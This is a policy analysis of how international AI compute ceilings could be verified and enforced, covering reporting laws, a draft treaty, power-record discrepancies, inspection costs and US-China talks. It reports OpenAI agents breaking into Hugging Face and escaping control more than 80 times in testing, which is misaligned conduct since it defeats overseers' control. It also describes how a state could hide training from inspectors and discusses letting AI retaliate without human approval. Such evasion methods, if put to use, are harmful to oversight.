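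These numbers are much higher than Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000 to 100,000. This is partly because they describe a secret project's total compute, which could be spread over several sites, and partly because the world would have ten times as many chips by then. The same percentages of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 280,000. One MIRI researcher, considering the treaty by Scher and colleagues, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 would escape monitoring. These estimates depend heavily on judgment, but they suggest that there would be fewer chips to hide if a treaty were signed before the world's stock grows much further.

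At 40% utilization, 500,000 H100-equivalents in one place would reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months, so a secret project of that size could break every ceiling proposed so far. Instead of relying on such a ceiling, AI 2040 proposes keeping the legal, monitored projects far ahead of any secret one. In the branch where the secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, legal AI research has about 100 million, or 200 times as many. AI 2040 predicts that algorithms will leak to the secret project but chips won't, so it proposes letting legal compute grow while restricting algorithmic progress.

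A low ceiling removes much of this protection. If legal developers must all stop at 10^24 FLOP, a hidden site needs only modest compute to train the most capable new model in the world. But Plan A's larger stock of legal chips would become dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Members of the AI 2040 team had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario and still consider their estimates very uncertain.

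## What must follow when a breach is suspected or found?

Verification ends with a finding, such as an undeclared building full of chips or an unexplained power bill. Enforcement is whatever someone then does to stop, undo or punish the breach. A government can enforce a domestic reporting duty by fining the developer, and a court can settle any dispute. States that have agreed to a compute ceiling have no such court above them, so the other parties have to apply pressure themselves.

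### Fines for developers that don't report

The three main reporting laws differ widely in how much a developer can lose.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | the European Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | a court, if the state attorney general sues |
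| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | a court, if the state attorney general sues |

The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. A $1 million fine would matter little to the same company, although an attorney general might be able to prove many violations.

The Commission can also order a developer to correct a breach. It can even have a model taken off the EU market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer that understated its compute would probably have to correct the figure, carry out the evaluations it had avoided and perhaps pay a fine.

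So far the Commission has publicly used only its power to request information and has announced no fines. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, has called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高. Benifei complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

California's response to the same incident shows what a domestic authority can do when a company won't cooperate. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered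 the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's cover page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws but doesn't mention SB 53. A state can therefore pursue an AI developer under older laws with broader remedies, and a judge can order the company to hand over what it has withheld.

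### The steps in a treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out what its members could do about a suspected breach. Its Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, makes the main decisions, and a technical body does the daily work.

| Step | Article | What the draft provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | X | the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China |
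| Request for explanation | XI | the suspected state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | X | the state must grant access within 24 hours of the council's call, up to 20 times a year |
| Switching chips off | VII | chips must stay off if the technical body can't verify what they are doing |
| Penalties | XI | the council can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and call for sanctions |
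| Denial of chips | VI | states outside the treaty can't normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them |
| Disruption | XII | a member may sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort |

If a government discovers a forbidden run on its own territory, it must halt the run and report it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. This procedure covers a company that breaks the rules without its government's knowledge, but a breach for which the government itself is responsible is harder to handle.

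Such a government would probably refuse a challenge inspection. A state that denies access has clearly broken its duty under the draft to grant it, but no clause treats refusal as proof of forbidden training. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume that the state is hiding a real one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption matters because inspectors who are refused entry may have no other evidence.

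But the suspected state may not need to refuse. Under Article III, the council acts only by consensus, and Article X requires consensus for a challenge inspection. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Either could also veto the technical body's decision to switch off its chips, and could veto an appeal to the UN Security Council.

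The procedure should work much better against a third country, because the United States and China could act together. In a dispute with each other, they could easily go from an unsatisfactory explanation straight to unilateral action. Article XII lets a member act on "credible evidence" without the council's prior approval. The member should normally try sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans first, and any attack must be proportionate and stop once the threat is gone. Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but neither country seems at all likely to keep that promise after a strike on its data centers.

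A state would still face pressure if it left the treaty. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. A state that wanted to leave in order to train a forbidden model would have little reason to comply.

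### What to do about ambiguous evidence

Most findings will be less clear than a hidden data center. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses that become more costly and intrusive:

1. The verifier asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It investigates the suspicious site more closely, for example by testing more samples or interviewing more staff.
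3. It asks for more information than inspections normally reveal. The operator's own employees might check the records first, with foreign inspectors reading the code only if that fails.
4. It demands that some or all of the chips be switched off while it investigates.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability.

The partial penalty is meant to stop a state from breaking a rule in many small steps, each too unclear to punish. It would also occasionally punish an innocent state, which could make the treaty less attractive to join.

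A closer investigation can discourage carelessness even without a penalty. When the IAEA can't reconcile a nuclear plant's records, it may have the plant's whole stock of material counted again. This is slow and expensive, so operators have a reason to keep good records.

### A 5% gap in the power record

Suppose a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s runs at full power for 30 days. At 700 watts per chip, meters record 5,040 megawatt-hours, but the operator's log explains only 4,800. The measured figure is 5% higher. If the extra 240 megawatt-hours powered hidden training at 40% utilization, the calculation would be:

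240,000 kWh ÷ 0.7 kW = about 343,000 chip-hours

343,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The gap could also have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues point out that the number of operations a chip performs per watt depends on its temperature, its clock speed and the type of work. Meta saw throughput vary by 1% to 2% over the day while training Llama 3. An operator may also run its chips less efficiently to answer customers faster. Verifiers might assume high efficiency so that nobody can hide work by running chips more efficiently than expected, but an honest operator with inefficient software could then be unable to account for all the power it used.

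A domestic regulator enforcing the EU's trigger of 10^25 FLOP would have little reason for alarm, because at this rate the unexplained work would take about 20 months to reach the trigger by itself. The regulator would ask for job records and have someone check the meters. It would investigate more closely if the developer had declared a model at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because the unexplained work could put that model just over the trigger. Even then, the likely result is a late notice and perhaps a fine.

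A rival state enforcing a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would see the gap as half of a forbidden training run. If the gap lasted another month, the total would reach the ceiling. If 20 clusters of this size had the same gap, the unexplained computation would equal almost ten forbidden runs a month. The rival might also suspect that the 5% gap was deliberate, since a careful cheat would try to keep hidden work within the usual measurement error.

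In both cases, the sensible first step is to ask what happened. But under the draft treaty, the suspected state has five days to explain, and a cluster this size could pass the ceiling in under three days if its owner used all of it for forbidden work. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the site more closely as soon as they asked. If they had reliable recordings of what each chip did, they could pick chips and times at random and ask the operator to account for them. If 5% of chip time were hidden, 60 of these checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least some of it.

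Inspectors could also have the cluster switched off. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, shutting down 10,000 chips for a week would cost about $3.4 million. That seems cheap compared with a crisis between two nuclear powers. Shutting down a million chips for a week would cost about $340 million, and governments would be much less willing to agree to that over a 5% discrepancy. The parties could make shutdowns less contentious by agreeing beforehand on how large a discrepancy triggers one and who pays if the operator turns out to be innocent.

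### What happened in earlier cases

North Korea is the best-known case of inspectors finding a problem and other states failing to fix it. In 1992, IAEA samples didn't match the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. The agency had also received intelligence from member states, and in February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1 the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council.

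The verification worked, and the board treated the refusal as a breach. But the council only called on North Korea to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium program for about eight years, then collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003. The council didn't impose broad sanctions until the country tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, more than 13 years after the first referral. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the sanctions didn't stop the program.

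The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger inspection procedure than the draft AI treaty does. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The accused state has no vote. But no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

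Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have preferred quieter consultations and other kinds of investigation to challenge inspections, even after chemical attacks in Syria. Investigators eventually blamed the Syrian government for several of those attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. A challenge inspection is a public accusation, and an accuser that finds nothing may look foolish or invite a demand in return. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by making some short-notice visits random, so a visit wouldn't imply suspicion.

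### Threatening each other's compute

The AI Futures Project's Plan A tries to avoid slow diplomacy through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put its new AI chips where its rival could quickly disable or destroy them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a group broadly sympathetic to the plan, gives the example of American data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival to keep running, which would require secure shutdown functions that nobody has built yet. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centers in Mongolia.

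This would give China a way to act without US permission, which the draft treaty's council can't offer. In theory, it would also make a breakdown of the deal less dangerous. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes the aim as making progress reversible, because the rivals would lose the compute added since the deal.

Forethought doubts that the rivals could detect a breach and respond quickly enough. Plan A lets compute grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase would make a runaway period of AI-driven research about five times faster. After the first hundredfold increase, it would be about 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year might take about two weeks. A few days' delay could then be too long, especially if the cheating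 country had already copied its best models to somewhere safe.

Forethought worries more that the wronged country would choose not to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works when fear of the response keeps both sides from attacking, but in Plan A, not attacking would let the cheating continue. If China destroyed American data centers, it would expect to lose its own in return. It might also fall further behind, because each country would keep some chips in storage that its rival couldn't reach, divided between them as compute was before the deal. Forethought estimates that China's compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth.

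The threat would also have to cover chip factories and robots, because a country that kept them could soon rebuild its data centers. Forethought thinks carrying out this threat would destroy most of the physical economy in both countries. It suggests that very reliable AI systems could retaliate without human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then cause as much destruction as a real breach.

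Such a drastic threat isn't much use against a 5% gap in a power record. Withholding the "continue" messages would be a milder response, since the rival could presumably restart the chips later. The parties would still have to decide when a finding was serious enough to act on. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, argues that the plan is only half a deal because it lacks decision procedures.

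### Why evidence isn't enough, and how it can still help

These cases support a general objection to relying on verification, which is that someone still has to decide that a discrepancy is a breach and accept the consequences of acting on it. Leaders who want to keep a treaty alive, or who fear a confrontation, may prefer an innocent explanation. In *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, an estimate for the Plan A scenario gives a covert project about a 10% chance of secretly producing AI that beats top human experts before 2040, and gives the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or becoming much weaker by then. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that political failure is a greater danger than undetected cheating.

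Shared evidence can persuade countries that wouldn't act on one government's word. Cutting off a violator's supply of advanced chips could require help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States. Their governments would find it easier to join if an international body had inspected the site under rules the accused state had accepted. Intelligence agencies often can't reveal how they know something, and after the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, other governments have good reason to ask for proof.

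Wider sanctions would also make a given chance of detection a stronger deterrent. In the earlier example of a state that would gain 100 by cheating, sanctions worth 20 required an 83% chance of timely detection. If more countries joined and raised the sanctions to 100, a 50% chance would be enough.

Joint pressure can work for a while, as it did with Iran. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from most of the sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

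Joint pressure is less likely to work against a great power. In 2018, NATO members agreed that Russia had deployed a missile that violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty the following year.

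## Which tier can states credibly impose on one another?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on how often each could inspect the other. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three visits a year, and Washington was asking for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some events would need on-site inspection, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the talks never produced a comprehensive ban.

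In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, for example by sampling the air for radioactive debris. Underground tests, which would have required inspectors to verify, stayed legal, and the two superpowers conducted more than a thousand of them over the next three decades.

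Governments negotiating over AI could do the same thing, agreeing on whatever they can already check and leaving the rest alone.

### What carries over to AI

Daley describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither number was derived from seismic data, and negotiators on AI would have to make the same kind of judgment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year. With better instruments, the parties might settle for ten, but no instrument can determine the right number.

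The 1963 treaty also worked because atmospheric tests are hard to hide, since their debris crosses borders. A training run releases only heat, and so does a data center answering customers' questions. An AI treaty that banned only what outsiders can observe would have to restrict large data centers or their operation, because it couldn't easily single out training.

The partial test ban was also useful in itself because it ended the fallout from American and Soviet tests, even though both countries kept developing weapons through underground tests. It's hard to see a similar benefit from a partial AI treaty, because a dangerous model from a small or hidden site that the treaty left alone would be as dangerous as one from anywhere else.

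Daley limits the nuclear analogy to methods of verification. Some nuclear treaties rested on rough parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other, and AI may lack that basis for restraint. If a small lead could turn into a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept a limit, or even to let a rival monitor it. In Gan's model, though, parity can make a pause harder to keep. In the example, deterring a rival that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring one with less compute, because the better-equipped rival can catch up sooner. The two countries would not be willing to pay for that much monitoring.

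### What four kinds of agreement would cost

Two governments could agree to exchange the reports their developers file, keep a registry of AI chips that both can check, ban training runs above a compute ceiling while monitoring the chips that stay on, or switch off all AI chips. The table compares these four options.

| | Exchange of national reports | Shared chip registry | Monitored ceiling | Full shutdown of AI chips |
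|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must verify | that declared figures are roughly right | how many chips exist, and where | that no run anywhere passes the limit | that known chips are off and no hidden ones are running |
| Access required | documents and answers to questions | chip factories, sales records, spot checks in data centers | constant access to data centers, plus a search for hidden sites | seals, power meters and repeat visits, plus a search for hidden sites |
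| Money | no published estimate | no published estimate for a treaty | no published total | no published estimate |
| Secrets exposed | few | numbers and locations of chips, perhaps including military ones | models, code and data, unless new tools protect them | numbers and locations of chips |
| Computing capacity lost | none | almost none | forbidden runs, several percent in overhead, and any chips that inspectors can't check | all of it |
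| Time to readiness | months | counting could start at once, but secure remote checks need better chips | disputed, from now to five years or more | soon, for known sites |

The money row is nearly empty because nobody has published a cost estimate for any of these agreements as a whole. The closest figure for a registry is the early estimate of under $1 million for software location checks, which are only part of what it would require.

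Visiting every data center above 10 megawatts to count its chips might cost about as much as the IAEA's nuclear safeguards do. In the early 2020s, the agency's regular budget for safeguards was about €150 million a year. It covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, which is close to the upper estimate for the number of data centers above 10 megawatts. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the agency's verification tools could offer AI governance.

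A ceiling would need more people. Checking training snapshots by Shavit's method would take about 1,500 inspectors for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, compared with the IAEA's 280. At the IAEA's cost per inspector, which includes its laboratories and cameras, they would cost about €800 million a year. The taps and sealed computers could cost far more. Twenty million H100s would cost about $625 billion at 2025 prices, so this equipment would cost about $60 billion at Cankaya's target of 10% of the hardware's price, or $6 billion at the ideal of 1%. Newer chips deliver the same computing for less money, which would reduce both estimates, but the estimates rest on an engineer's target and could also be too low.

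Idle chips would cost more than any of this. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a year's use of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 is worth about $280 billion. This is only a rough measure of the loss, since shutting off the chips would completely change prices and a ceiling would forbid some of their training work anyway. It still suggests that governments should worry less about paying inspectors than about how many chips have to stay off because nobody can check them.

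Gan treats the cost of monitoring as a parameter in a model, so the paper can't supply the figure missing from the table, but the model does show how sensitive an agreement might be to that cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries in the example would pay for it until about month 32 of a pause instead of month 19. If it cost twice as much, the pause would never be worth starting. If both countries continue safety research during the pause and can verify that they are doing so, the limit moves from month 19 to between month 25 and month 26. The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to last five years, longer than any of these.

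Gan's monitoring cost also counts only resources, not what a country loses by letting a rival inspect it. Daley thinks this loss may grow as AI gets better at analyzing data, because the same chip logs then help inspectors catch more violations but also reveal more about the owner's research. The owner then wants to share less data, which leaves the other side less certain of compliance. Politicians who dislike the agreement can cite this uncertainty to demand more inspections. An agreement could therefore become harder to sustain even as the monitoring tools improve.

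### Why a shutdown is easier to check than a ceiling

For known data centers, each stricter rule is harder to verify than the last, but only up to a point.

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization, which at 700 watts per chip is about 490 megawatt-hours of electricity. If the run happens in a hall of 10,000 H100s that is supposed to be off, all of that electricity shows up on a meter that should read almost nothing. Inspectors need a meter, a seal and someone to check both. If the hall is legally serving customers at full power, the chips use about 5,040 megawatt-hours in 30 days, and inspectors have to work out that a tenth of it went to something else. They need job records, network taps, reruns and a good understanding of the owner's software to do that.

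A shutdown also prevents a country from using its legal chips to help a secret training run, which remains possible under a ceiling. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer then adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. Making the attempts is inference, and it uses most of the computing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a country could make the attempts on its declared inference servers and do the adjusting at a secret site with perhaps 5% of its chips. The difficult part is getting the results past the inspectors, but the article notes that the reruns in current prototypes tolerate about 1% of unexplained output, which the country could use for its best attempts. In the extreme case, 19 legal chips would help each hidden one, whereas under a shutdown the hidden chips would have to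 do all the work.

Inspectors could also close most of this route with tighter reruns, or by proving that nearly all of a server's memory is holding the declared model. The same article judges that, with a year's notice, governments could securely remove the fast cables between racks and limit bandwidth, and could "probably" set up reruns of outputs and proofs of memory or work. It calls near-total memory wipes "maybe impractical". It first described whether inference could be verified at short notice as an open question, but a later edit calls this feasible and predicts prototypes within months.

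None of this makes hidden sites easier to find. A shutdown could make them more attractive, because a secret cluster is more valuable when every legal one is off. The switched-off chips would also still exist, and a country that broke the seals on a million H100s and got them running again could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes and 10^27 in about a month. Inspectors would want to make restarting slow, perhaps by removing power equipment or storing essential parts elsewhere under joint guard. The problem is worse under a ceiling, since chips already serving customers can switch to training without being reconnected.

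The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines the two approaches by requiring chips to stay switched off if inspectors can't verify their work. Poor verification would therefore leave chips idle, which gives their owners a strong reason to want better tools. If inspectors could check only half of the 16 million working chips, the other half would lose about $140 billion a year in rent at $2 per chip per hour, or $2.7 billion a week. A research program that brought adequate tools forward by a few weeks would probably pay for itself.

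The height of the ceiling matters as much as the choice between a ceiling and a shutdown. At the same rental price, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion, which very few organizations can spend on one model. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which many universities and startups could afford. Scher and colleagues list two openly released models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose training used only four to five times the compute their ceiling allows. A lower ceiling therefore adds thousands of possible violators, who could hide their runs at smaller sites. They may also be able to use hardware that no registry covers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialized AI chips and leave open whether consumer graphics cards could produce a violation.

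### Is a ceiling ready now?

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. Inspectors can start with continuous physical access to existing chips, so the agreement doesn't rely on new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms would come later and mainly allow more kinds of safe use with fewer inspections. They also list serious drawbacks to starting early: leaks of sensitive information, the loss of the American lead, beneficial capabilities that nobody gets to build, costs to industry and financial markets, and some risk of helping authoritarian governments.

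They also warn that new training methods could weaken the plan, and by "today" they meant 2025. MIRI has since amended the draft to deal with distributed training, and there are now many more chips to find. The claim may still be right, but it gets a little weaker with each month of inaction.

In August 2026, AI Frontiers published a bolder version of the same argument. It proposed "whole-lab inspection," in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access, could question employees at their desks, and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already record this material for their own purposes, so the inspectors could use existing systems and have AI agents search the records for violations. The article compares this to American and Russian inspectors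 walking into each other's bases and counting warheads by hand. It calls the scheme low-cost but gives no figure.

Whole-lab inspection would expose nearly every technical secret a company has. AI Frontiers argues that the secrets are already leaking, because employees change jobs and talk, and because states can bribe insiders or hack the networks. That seems fair for research ideas. But a spy usually gets fragments, while an invited inspector could search everything, and the argument doesn't address laboratories that work for an army. It is also hard to imagine the US government, which tightened its chip controls against China again in November 2026, letting Chinese officials read OpenAI's code. Inspection also covers only the labs that inspectors know about. The article proposes finding others through chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use, all of which have gaps.

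Harack and colleagues, who estimate five years of serious effort, set a higher standard. They want each side to be able to check the other without either exposing its most important secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published their report, considers this standard necessary because a scheme that would be fine for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring governments or companies to reveal their secrets at all.

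Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the same goal. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, some built into chips, some attached to them, and some based on people, such as whistleblower programs. A state that cheated would have to get past several layers at once, so no single layer has to be perfect. But several of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a serious attack, and they want major progress on these before states rely on the layers.

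These positions conflict less than they appear to. A government frightened enough to open its laboratories, or to switch off whatever it can't open, could start with existing methods. A government that wants to keep its secrets and keep its chips running has to wait for tools that nobody has finished. There is still a factual dispute about how long those tools will take, which the current pilots should help settle. But much of the argument is about what governments would be willing to give up, and engineers have no special insight into that. "Feasible" in this literature often means feasible for governments that have already agreed. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, explicitly assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

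### Starting with reports and tightening later

Many people who doubt that a ceiling is possible soon would start with something smaller. Lifland, for example, would begin with audited disclosures of how companies use their compute. Daley considers a US-China agreement on "reciprocal warning". Each country would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it, and the run could then go ahead. A jointly governed secretariat would receive records from laboratories and cloud providers, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access when it found a discrepancy.

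An agreement between states to warn one another is an international version of a reporting trigger, so it could tolerate gaps that a cap couldn't. Daley calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap but still useful, because governments that know what is coming are less likely to be surprised into a costly emergency response.

Even strong supporters of a ceiling expect to reach it in steps. Scher and colleagues include a staged plan for moving from the present situation to their full agreement. Such a plan depends on the early steps producing what the later ones need.

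If two states exchanged reports, they would have to agree on what counts as a training run and how to add up its compute. Officials would learn who the main developers are on both sides and get practice at reading each other's figures. The exchange could also make domestic rules easier to pass because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, countries might refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see rivals behaving similarly.

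China may be better prepared than the United States for an agreement to share compute figures. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China has spent four years building the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models. The US federal government dropped its compute reporting rule in January 2025, so it would first need a way to collect the figures.

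Checking reports would not fully prepare an office to enforce a ceiling on training compute. Enforcement would also require finding undeclared data centers and telling training from inference in someone else's data center, and an office learns very little about either from years of checking declared figures.

Nuclear testing shows how progress can stall after a first agreement. The next limit after the 1963 treaty came in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. As is usual with ceilings, compliance was hard to verify, because measuring the size of an explosion took more precision than detecting it. Washington doubted its estimates of Soviet tests, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on measurements at the test sites. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions followed in 1996, but it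 still isn't in force, even though the technical capacity developed over about three decades and the treaty's worldwide sensor network can detect quite small tests. The 1963 treaty may have contributed to this delay by ending the fallout that had alarmed the public.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which Gan cites as proof that rivals can cooperate, is a more encouraging precedent. In 1987 its members agreed to partial cuts and reported their own production figures. Within five years they had agreed to end production of the main chemicals in developed countries. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes, and members' reports could be checked against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Self-reporting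 could support a prohibition there because cheating was detectable in the air, but hidden training leaves no comparable trace.

This history suggests starting with the chip registry, or at least alongside the reports. A missed report can be filed a year late, but a chip left unregistered for a year may be impossible to find, and the number of unregistered chips is growing. If the world's stock keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach about 310 million H100-equivalents by late 2028, and a registry that missed 1% of them would miss 3.1 million. After a few years of reporting without registration, a ceiling would be much harder to enforce than one adopted now.

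A staged treaty could also make stopping harder by fixing the dates of later stages in advance, so that governments would have to vote to delay a stage rather than to begin it. Each side would probably want an escape clause in case the verification tools for the next stage failed their tests. A government that had changed its mind could misuse that clause, but it would have to do so publicly.

Exchanging reports also has some value even if governments never find the will to impose a compute ceiling, because it leaves them better informed. The main danger is that they mistake the exchange for protection.

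### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the US and Chinese governments were talking regularly about AI, but not about limits on training. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, and the talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later, President Xi Jinping visited the White House and urged safeguards on AI, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times (2026), in *‘Under human control’*.

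The visit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two countries' official statements side by side. Apart from the name, the statements are almost identical, and they commit the countries to exchanging views on risks and benefits and to setting up a channel for incidents.

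In November, Bessent added that the dialogue would cover methods of testing models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). This is probably the closest the two sides have come to a reporting regime. But sharing a test method is different from sharing its results, and an alert about an incident comes after the model exists.

The leaders' statements were further apart. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, 2026, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*). Xi called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Xi's position sounds friendlier to limits, though a country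 with far less computing power has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. None of the announced steps would admit foreign inspectors to a Chinese or American data center.

Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told reporters (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). One country would find it very hard to confirm that a person had approved another country's strike. The pledge shows that the two governments will make promises about AI that they can't check, at least when they have to give up little to keep them, but a compute ceiling would require both to give up a lot.

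Chips remain the hardest subject because a shared registry would require each country to open its supply chain to the other, and Washington is still using its control of the chip supply chain against China. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under license, and that China was ordering few because it is trying to build its own supply. If that continues, American sales records will cover fewer of China's chips each year, and a registry will depend more on access to Chinese factories. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.
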